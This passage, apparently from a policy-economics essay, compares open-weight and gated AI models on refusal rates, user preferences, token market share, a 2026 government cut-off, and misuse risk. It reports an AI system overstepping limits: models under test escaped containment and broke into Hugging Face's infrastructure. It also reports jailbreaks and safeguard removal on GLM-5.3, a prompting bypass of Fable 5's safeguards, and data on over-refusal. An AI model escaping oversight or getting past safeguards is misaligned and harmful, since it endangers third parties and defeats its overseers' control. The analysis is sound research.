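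That is a heavy penalty, but it rarely applied, because ethical refusals made up only 2.7 per cent of all responses. A typical model that stopped refusing altogether would have won only about one percentage point more of its comparisons (0.027 × 37).

Voters also disliked some refusals more than others. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text, did not flag 70 per cent of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7 per cent of the time on unflagged requests and 11 per cent on flagged ones, rising to 15 per cent where the request concerned illegal activity. Models that raised an ethical concern but answered anyway won 27 per cent of their comparisons with ordinary answers, so voters minded a warning far less than a refusal. Visitors to the site choose to be there and may not resemble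 other users. Their votes also don't measure whether a refusal was justified, since someone who wants dangerous information will prefer the model that supplies it.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested different ways of refusing. The study recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them eight requests, along with a motive to imagine. A participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend a particular group. Participants then saw one of five kinds of response, from a flat refusal to a full answer, and rated it on seven-point scales. This produced 3,840 rated responses.

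People preferred full answers whether they were playing an innocent user or a malicious one, and the imagined motive had almost no effect on their ratings. Among the refusals, partial compliance, which gives general information but no usable specifics, did best. It lowered satisfaction, perceived helpfulness and willingness to use the model again less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

A gated company could therefore remove much of the resentment and still withhold what it wants to. But partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, means withholding information without telling the user, and some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice. They also had no real task to finish, so a vague answer didn't hold them up. Hugging Face's staff had an attack to analyse, so a vague answer would have been as useless to them as a refusal, and they would have taken longer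 to recognise it as one.

How often users meet refusals depends heavily on what they ask and which model and provider they use. A comparison in May 2026 gave 19 leading models the same 141 prompts from biological research. The prompts were in matched sets of three, each with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version (one that could serve both research and weapons) of the same framing. The models' strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. A model's country of origin didn't predict its rate, though only one model was European. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through other providers. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, which suggests that they came more from a standard filter around the models than from the models themselves.

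A biologist whose model refuses nineteen requests in twenty has a strong reason to switch, but this can benefit a gated competitor with a more accurate filter as easily as it benefits an open model. Grok 4.20, a closed model from xAI, was the best of the 19 models at refusing the dangerous versions of requests while answering the harmless ones, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall.

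### How strict rules help weaker models compete

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, analyzed how differences in quality and restrictions affect a market. They used votes from LMArena to estimate a discrete-choice model, a standard tool in economics that assigns each option a value and converts those values into the probability that a person picks each one. In their version, users differ in how much they want to make risky requests, and they look for the AI model that gives the best response, allowing for the chance that it refuses.

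A stripped-down example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a closed model's answers are worth 2 units to the user, an open model's answers are worth 1, and a refusal is worth nothing. Neither model refuses safe requests. On risky ones, the closed model refuses 60 per cent of the time and the open model 10 per cent, so the expected values are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. People's tastes vary, so the better option doesn't win every time. The usual formula gives the closed model a share of

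1 ÷ (1 + e^(open value − closed value))

| Request | Closed value | Open value | Closed model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Risky, each model keeps its own rules | 0.8 | 0.9 | 48% |
| Risky, both refuse 60% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Risky, both refuse 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 71% |

The weaker model gets slightly more than half of the risky requests, but only because the stronger, closed model refuses so many of them. Applying the same refusal rule to both models removes that advantage, whether the rule is strict or lenient. If a fifth of all requests are risky, the closed model's overall share rises from 68 per cent to 70 per cent under the strict rule and 73 per cent under the lenient one.

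Kireyev and Vitorino also estimated that proprietary models gave better responses and held larger market shares but refused more often, which let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. Making every model follow the same moderation policy could therefore concentrate the market further among proprietary developers. LMArena picks the competing models at random and hides their names, so its votes record which answers people like. Estimating market shares from those votes requires assuming that people would choose a service the same way.

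This result supports part of the preference argument, because it shows that some demand for open models exists because closed ones refuse requests. But it finds that demand only for risky prompts, where the stakes argument is strongest. Strict rules drive users such as novelists and security researchers towards open models, along with some of the people the rules are meant to stop.

In the stripped-down model, if the open model's answers improve until they are also worth 2, the open and gated models split the safe requests evenly, and the open one gets 73 per cent of the risky ones. If both then improve to 4 with refusal rates unchanged, the open model's share of the risky requests rises to 88 per cent, because each refusal now deprives the user of a better answer. This second increase stops once a task reaches saturation and answers stop gaining value. The preference argument therefore depends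 far more on open models catching up than on users ceasing to care about intelligence.

### Tokens and dollars

OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many competing models. Nagle and Yue found that closed models still took about 80 per cent of the tokens there in 2025, at about six times the price of open models. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports that Nagle and Yue also found customers kept choosing closed models when an open one was cheaper and performed better.

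By June 2026 the shares had nearly reversed. The investor Tunguz calculated from OpenRouter's figures that open-weight models produced 69.1 per cent of the tokens that could be assigned to either group. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and one of GLM 5.3 Flash in the top three places, with Claude Opus 5.5 fourth. The top three all come from Chinese developers known for releasing open-weight models.

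The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, and reports spending as well as tokens. The April and June figures come from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August shares come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average price of a closed-model token divided by that of an open-model token.

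| Month in 2026 | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | about 3 or more |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 8 |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the open share of tokens had passed 70 per cent, so open models came to handle most of the tokens on both services within about a year. Their share of spending was much smaller in August, when closed models still accounted for 86 per cent of the money spent through Vercel's gateway.

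Use of closed models grew even as their share fell, and most of the work that open models gained was new. Total volume on Vercel's gateway rose 59 per cent in July, with closed models processing about 43 per cent more tokens than in June and spending on them up about 30 per cent. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the platform's weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. If closed models had 80 per cent of the first figure and 31 per cent of the second, their traffic grew about eighteenfold.

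Customers' choices fit the distinction between routine and valuable tasks. In coding, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than four fifths of the money. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how good a model the task requires, then look for a low price among models that meet that standard. DeepSeek's gains came largely from Google, which had been strong in cheap, high-volume work such as personal assistants, so those customers moved from one company's inexpensive hosted model to another's.

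Customers paid more at the top of the market, although Vercel notes that switching models takes a one-line change. The average Anthropic token cost 3.4 times as much as other providers' in June and 4.4 times as much in July. Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June, returned in July and soon accounted for 13 per cent of all spending. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing models were already good enough for customers' most valuable work. But Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 also began to take some of that work. These open models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, and they accounted for almost all of the July rise in open models' share of spending.

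These figures describe developers and their software. By November 2026, agents were sending 79 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. An agent may reread its own work dozens or hundreds of times during one task, and each rereading adds tokens, so one company's busy agent can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions. Vercel also sells the service it reports on, values spending at list prices and counts only four open-weight developers in its token shares. In June, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in production.

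Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, suggest a much smaller shift. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1 per cent of businesses buying AI paid for platforms that serve open models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January.

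### What the general public uses

In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the previous month, and weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 2026). ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent of them, Gemini for 25 per cent, Claude for 7 per cent and DeepSeek for 0.6 per cent. DeepSeek processed more than a fifth of the tokens on Vercel's gateway that same month.

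About 45 per cent of respondents had heard of DeepSeek and nearly 10 per cent had used it in the past month, but at most about one in sixteen of those recent users had made it their main assistant. This is a poor measure of how many people want open weights, because the survey didn't cover models that people run on their own computers, and DeepSeek's app is a hosted service with its own rules. It does show that the token counts are weak evidence of what the public uses.

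Zou also asked respondents to choose between pairs of imaginary subscriptions, six times each. The plans differed in price, in whether people at the company might review conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them and in whether answers contained advertising. From the choices, Zou estimated how much more people would pay to avoid each feature:

| Feature avoided | Value per month |
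|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

Respondents valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they didn't consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. A person who runs an open model at home avoids both human review and training on their conversations, so these sums are a rough indication of what openness could be worth to the public. Respondents to the experiment spent no real money, though, and few people act on their privacy concerns. More than 80 per cent were worried about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for more privacy, and about 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. A gated company could also provide much of the same benefit without releasing weights by promising not to review conversations, provided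 customers believe the promise.

Users didn't place more trust in the more lenient assistants either. Among respondents who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59 per cent put Claude above ChatGPT and 66 per cent put it above Gemini. Anthropic's service was the strictest in the biology comparison and also took the most money on Vercel's gateway. This suggests that a company can be very strict on one subject without losing the customers who never ask about it. It isn't evidence that users like strict filters, because few people ask about pathogens and most of the gateway's customers want help with software.

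### Price, privacy, customisation and refusals

Open models differ from closed ones in several ways, so their rising share of tokens doesn't by itself show why customers chose them. Price is the best-supported explanation. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer et al., 2025), a study of usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, found that open models were 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of the same intelligence. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2 per cent in August, when open models took the majority of tokens. In July, the average price had fallen by 13.6 per cent, entirely because customers moved to cheaper models.

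The most likely reasons for the shift to open models are that they improved and that the use of agents spread. Lower prices alone can't explain it, because open models were already much cheaper in 2025, when closed ones had 80 per cent of the tokens. Agents make the same price gap matter more because they use many more tokens. Suppose a closed model charges $6 per million tokens and an open one $1. A question that uses 2,000 tokens costs 1.2 cents or 0.2 cents, a difference few people would notice. An agent that uses 5 million tokens on a task costs $30 or $5, which gives the customer a good reason to look for an alternative.

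Privacy and customisation matter to some businesses, and Fortune lists both, along with price, among the attractions of open models. They can't explain much of the growth on Vercel's gateway, because its token shares for open models count only requests that the four developers served themselves, and customers of a hosted model give up much of that privacy and control. But gateway figures leave out people who run models on their own machines. These people care most about privacy and control, and some have removed a model's refusals, so the gateways probably undercount the kind of user the preference argument describes.

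Lisk (2026), a student paper from New York University, comes closer to testing whether openness itself matters. It estimated how customers moved between groups of models on OpenRouter from August 2025 to February 2026, and found that they switched far more among open models and among proprietary ones than between the two. Customers who valued something that all open models offer would behave this way, but customers who only wanted to save money would behave in much the same way, because open models also tend to be cheap.

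Developers don't always have to choose a single model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. According to Caoui's summary, Demirer and colleagues found that most firms send the great majority of their requests to one model. Both findings can be true if firms use a main model and a few others for particular jobs. In Zou's survey, 43 per cent of consumers deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. Many customers could therefore already keep an open model as a backup.

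None of the usage data includes how often each model refused, so almost all the evidence on how refusals affect market share comes from Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates. They based these estimates on votes by people comparing single answers. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for companies running agents, which pay for most of the tokens.

### How to test for a preference against constraints

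A good test would offer people two versions of the same model that differ only in what they refuse. Open weights make this practical. A hosting company could sell an open model alongside a copy retrained to refuse less, with the same price, speed and privacy terms, after checking that the retraining hadn't damaged the copy's other abilities. If well-informed customers chose the permissive copy even for ordinary work, that would show they prefer having fewer restrictions for its own sake. If they used it only after the original refused a request, they would prefer it only for those requests.

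Price enters the test once the two versions no longer cost the same. An experiment like Zou's could add quality and refusal rate to the features of each imaginary plan and estimate

value of a plan = a × quality − b × refusal rate − c × price

Here b ÷ c is the extra money a person would pay for fewer refusals, and b ÷ a is the quality they would give up for them. The preference argument predicts that b ÷ a rises as models become more capable. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on the same tasks with successive generations of models. If b ÷ a stayed flat while open models kept gaining customers, lower prices and better quality would be the more likely reasons.

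The closest existing evidence covers a single year. Caoui used LMArena votes to estimate how much more users gained from AI models in July 2025 than in July 2024, and attributed 61 per cent of the improvement to greater intelligence. For coding the figure was 71 per cent. Tone, readability and formatting accounted for between 44 and 47 per cent of the improvement in practical advice. Intelligence was still the main source of improvement, but noticeably less so in everyday tasks, which is roughly where saturation should begin if the preference argument is right. Caoui didn't estimate a separate value for fewer refusals, though voters strongly disliked tentative answers.

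Complaints about refusals could also grow without any change in users' priorities, because developers may tighten their filters as models become more dangerous, and may do it badly. In the May 2026 biology comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions at telling harmless requests from risky ones, and it caught no more of the dual-use requests. A user who left because of that change might care about refusals as much as before but be getting more of them. The experiment above would distinguish this from a change in priorities, because it would state each plan's refusal rate.

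## Dependence on gatekeepers and the concentration of power

Someone who never meets a refusal may still have reason to worry about relying on a gated model. The company that runs it can withdraw it, change it or read what users type, and these powers matter more once people have handed the model work they used to do themselves. This dependence argument is a stronger case for openness than the preference argument, because it doesn't require anyone to dislike refusals or to stop caring about intelligence. It has five steps:

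1. As models become more capable, people hand them more work and find it harder to manage without them.
2. Whoever controls a gated model can cut off, alter or watch its use.
3. Competition and law only partly restrain that control.
4. Someone who holds a copy of the weights escapes it.
5. So greater capability makes closed models riskier to rely on, and openness more valuable.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property. If AI becomes central to the economy, such ownership could be the difference between living as "free yeomen" and living as "corporate serfs". Yeomen farmed land they owned, while serfs worked a lord's land on the lord's terms.

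How much people rely on a model depends on what they could do without it. Suppose a firm gets $1,000 worth of work a day from a model, and its staff could do $900 worth without it. Losing the model for 19 days then costs the firm $1,900. If the staff have forgotten how to do the work and could manage only $200 worth a day, the same interruption costs $15,200. Better models tend to widen the gap between what people can do with a model and what they can do without one, both because the models do more and because people get out of practice.

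But when several companies sell equally good models, a customer can depend heavily on AI without depending much on any one of them, so the argument is strongest where there are few suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88 per cent of American enterprises' working traffic to hosted language models.

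### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had unusually strict safeguards against hacking, and a small group of approved organisations got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of their report.

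On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter's requirement that Anthropic get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

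On this wording, the order was a licence requirement, and Americans in the United States could have kept using both models. But it also covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

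According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might deploy the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but if its tests were sound, the order took away an ability that people could easily get elsewhere.

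The department relaxed the order in stages. In a second letter on 26 June, it allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations. Lutnick kept the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

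Law did little to restrain the order. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that under the department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software did not count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the controls ended after negotiations between Anthropic and the department. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

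The case also shows that a government, not only a company, can act as a gatekeeper. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5 and couldn't. A government can restrict access to a hosted model against the wishes of the host and its customers, so even a well-intentioned company can't guarantee access.

### Altering and watching

Fable 5's customers also encountered the other two powers. The model launched with hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing advanced language models. After researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit can be worse than an open refusal because the user may never think to look for another model.

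The model that returned in July also differed slightly from the one that had disappeared. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company admits that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Customers had no say in this, but they got notice of each blocked request, and a weaker model answered it.

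Anthropic stores what Fable's users send for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and it acknowledges that this policy hurts it with customers. Stored records are much more dangerous for some people. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest. If the dissident uses a hosted model, the authorities may later demand her records from the company, or a spy may steal them, even if the company behaves well. Hosted services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have.

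### How buyers and rivals responded

The research firm Gartner told chief information officers to pay for backup models and prepare to switch at once (*U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy*). Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the browser maker Mozilla, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that every buyer had learned that the most capable AI "has a shutdown switch" (quoted in Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences*). AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that European politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders called for more domestic control over AI.

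Rivals used the cut-off to promote their own models. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM 5.2 and cited the cut-off as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", as Lawfare reported. Large models take a long time to train, so the order probably changed how these companies sold their models more than what they built.

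Spending data suggest a less dramatic reaction. Many customers on Vercel's gateway went straight back to Fable 5 in July, although they had just lost access to it. Open models also gained share that month, but they had already been gaining, and the gateway's figures can't isolate the effect of the cut-off. Buyers may have kept Fable as their main model while arranging a backup, a sensible approach that Gartner recommended and that would leave the gatekeeper with most of its business.

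### The July letter

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which overtook Fable 5 on a prominent coding leaderboard within a day. Reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open weights. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend. By August the letter had about 270 signatories, including Amazon, AMD and Intel, but not Anthropic.

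Most of the signatories had something to gain. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and cloud companies rent out the machines. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models want those models to be cheap. Reflection, whose head of AI governance wrote the World Economic Forum article, was among the first to sign, and Vercel, whose usage figures show open models gaining ground, signed later. OpenAI and Google sell gated models, but the letter didn't commit them to publishing anything. Anthropic's abstention fits its interests too. The investor Bill Gurley, quoted by The Next Web, said open weights compete with the company's "corporate economic strategy".

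The signatories argue that customers who hold the weights can keep their own data, adapt the model, run it where they like and avoid being locked into one provider. As an organisation builds specialised versions and knowledge around a model, it has more to lose if the provider changes the terms. The signatories also argue that many companies can build on published weights, which creates competition among developers, cloud services, chipmakers and applications. They add that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

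Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic within days. He agreed that open weights give customers greater control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", but disputed that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He also called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His agreement about control is stronger evidence than many more signatures would be, because Anthropic earns its money from gated access.

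The competition argument is weaker. Published weights let hosts compete to run the same model, which lowers its price and makes each host easy to replace. But publishing weights does less to create new developers of leading models, because training one remains expensive. Alexander notes that opponents of OpenAI's original plan to be open feared that anyone with an open model could become a leading laboratory. In practice, people can use such a model but can't easily improve on it.

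### The gatekeeper's own systems

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Access rules limit what outsiders can do with a model, so they protect the public from other users but not from the developer's own systems or mistakes. They did not apply in this case because the models were running inside OpenAI and no outsider had misused them.

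The victim had been attacked by one closed developer's systems, and restrictions on closed models then hindered its response. It needed a model that no closed developer could withhold, so its staff analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, which Z.ai had published the day after Fable 5 became unavailable.

The breach is weaker evidence for open weights than it first appears. Publishing the models wouldn't have prevented it, because a developer has to run a model before releasing it and is therefore the first to be exposed to its faults. It would also have given everyone else the same hacking ability. The remedy for an escape during testing is better containment, and outsiders with the authority to check it. The breach does support keeping an open model in reserve, as Hugging Face recommended.

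### Whether a downloaded copy frees its owner

German, Italian and Australian authorities have acted against DeepSeek's hosted app because it sends what users type to China. The Atlantic Council points out that this concern doesn't apply to copies that people run on their own hardware. The fourth step of the argument is true for those who can run a model, because their copy keeps working whatever the developer or its government decides.

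But few people can run the best open models, and the people with the strongest reason to avoid hosted models are often the least able to run their own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough to run the assistants that activists need.

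Everyone else must rent machines, which makes the owner of the machines a gatekeeper too. eWeek's *Europe's AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* reports that European AI companies still depend heavily on American clouds and chips. This dependence is milder than relying on a gated model, because another host can run the same weights, whereas only Anthropic and its chosen partners could have restored Fable 5. But switching hosts helps only if the new host is beyond the reach of whoever caused the problem.

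Lawfare makes a similar point about countries that adopt Chinese models, comparing free weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese firms used to enter foreign telephone networks. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Weights are easier to replace than a telephone network, but the chips, software and technical support that go with them may not be.

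Distribution can become concentrated as well. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $11.9 billion, and The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027. Jensen Huang promised that the site would stay open to all and wouldn't require developers to use Nvidia's technology. But Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that the purchase will let the largest AI chipmaker see which models and data are becoming popular. People will keep the files they have already downloaded, but one company will have a lot of influence over which others they find.

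Owning a copy of a model also does little to counter power that comes from scale, because someone with a thousand times as many chips can run roughly a thousand times as many copies. Publishing some models doesn't affect the ones that developers keep secret, either. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will train the most powerful model for its own army and police, which could happen whether or not other models are open.

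### When open developers stop publishing

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Customers who turn to them to escape the US government's decisions therefore come to depend on the Chinese government's decisions for new versions. According to CNAS, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in early July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release.

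Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a tiered system in which developers would release basic capabilities freely and submit the most advanced ones to a security review, while the most sensitive models would stay inside China. After Beijing announced draft export controls in October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw signs that China was moving away from its long support for open weights, a change that would affect other countries' hopes of AI sovereignty.

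Dependence on a publisher is still less dangerous than dependence on a host. If Z.ai stopped publishing, users of GLM 5.2 would have months or years to find a replacement, whereas Fable 5's users had no notice. But an end to new releases would most hurt people who need up-to-date models, the same people who, according to the dependence argument, were supposed to benefit most from open weights. If Beijing holds back only the strongest models, open weights will remain a good safeguard for ordinary work but will offer little protection for the most demanding work.

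### Protection without open weights

Contracts can limit some of these powers. A company can promise to give notice before it changes a model, limit what it records and compensate customers for interruptions. Such promises bind the company but not the state, so they wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a better law that requires a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would have made a sudden cut-off less likely for both closed and open models.

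Competition already protects many businesses. According to a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, which DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites, 81 per cent of enterprises use three or more families of models. Whether a second closed model is a good enough backup depends on what goes wrong. Suppose the firm in the earlier example could get $900 of work a day from a rival American closed model, $700 from its own copy of an open one and $200 from its staff alone. A 19-day interruption would then cost:

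| Backup | One company's models go dark | All American closed models go dark |
|---|---|---|
| Rival American closed model | $1,900 | $15,200 |
| Own copy of an open model | $5,700 | $5,700 |
| None | $15,200 | $15,200 |

On these invented figures, which omit the cost of setting up each backup, the open copy is better only if more than two in seven interruptions affect every American developer at once. A firm can also keep both backups, or use a closed model from another country.

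The June 2026 restrictions applied to the most powerful models and not to older ones, but they affected more than one company. According to Mayer Brown, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request on the day of Lutnick's second letter. An official told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Customers who need the best model can therefore lose access to several at once, and there may be no open model of equal strength. Those who can manage with last year's closed model will probably keep access to it.

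Governments could also provide models themselves, as they do roads and schools, but most can't afford to. Brookings judges that scattered national projects with budgets in the low billions of dollars are unlikely to change the balance between the superpowers and everyone else. Open weights make a more modest version affordable. Two days after the cut-off, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The city could do this without hundreds of millions of dollars or anyone's permission because Alibaba had published Qwen's weights.

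## The argument that capability raises the stakes of misuse

Rio de Janeiro's government didn't have to tell anyone what it wanted Qwen for, and neither does anybody else who downloads a model. The stakes argument is about the few people who want one in order to do serious harm:

1. More capable models let more people attempt serious harm, or succeed at it.
2. A gate stops a meaningful share of those people.
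3. Nobody can recall published weights, and people who hold them can remove the safeguards.
4. So the value of a gate rises with capability.

The third premise is the least controversial, because it follows from the nature of a published file. The first two are claims about attackers, and the evidence for them is much stronger in computer security than in biology. The conclusion also depends on how much gated access burdens people who aren't attackers.

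### What a gate is worth

The expected loss from misuse in a year is

N × q × H

where N is the number of people who would try to do a certain kind of harm, q is the chance that each of them succeeds, and H is the damage from one success. The following example is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figures. Suppose 1,000 people a year would attempt an attack that does $10 billion of damage when it succeeds. A gate stops 80 per cent of them, and its refusals, delays and identity checks cost legitimate users $2 billion.

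| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Each attacker's chance of success (q) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss without a gate | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss the gate prevents | $0.8 billion | $8 billion |
| Cost to legitimate users | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Net value of the gate | −$1.2 billion | +$6 billion |

With the weaker model, the gate costs more than it saves, so publishing the weights is the better choice. A tenfold rise in q makes gating the better choice, even though the gate and the number of attackers stay the same. The gate breaks even when q is 0.025 per cent, or one success in 4,000 attempts. Greater capability could also raise N, because people who would not try something hopeless may try it once it looks feasible.

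The most doubtful assumption is that the cost to legitimate users stays fixed. When a stronger model refuses a request, the user loses a better answer, so the cost should rise too. If that cost also rose tenfold, to $20 billion, the gate would again do more harm than good. The conclusion follows only if the harm a gate prevents grows faster than its cost to legitimate users.

The first step of the preference argument makes this more likely. If users' tasks have reached saturation, users lose little when a developer withholds the strongest model, while an attacker whom that model helps past the main obstacle goes from almost no chance of success to a real one. In work that is far from saturation, such as medical research, the loss to users and the risk of misuse both grow, and it isn't obvious which is greater.

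### Who gets past a gate

No one has measured what share of attackers a gate stops, so the 80 per cent is a guess. The best evidence concerns the safeguards themselves. An Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), tested the open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

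Resisting simple techniques is a low bar, however. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts, but the group had already broken into some of its targets. Gated access didn't keep the attackers out, but it allowed the company to stop them, which a publisher of weights couldn't have done.

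A gate probably works best against people with little skill or patience, who were less likely to succeed anyway. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 attackers in the example are novices with a 0.05 per cent chance each, and the other ten are experts with a 5 per cent chance each. Together they still average about one success a year. If the 800 people the gate stops are all novices, it prevents only about $4 billion of the expected loss. The gate is still worth its $2 billion cost, but its net benefit falls from $6 billion to about $2 billion. The share of attackers stopped is therefore a poor measure of a gate's value unless we also know how likely those attackers were to succeed.

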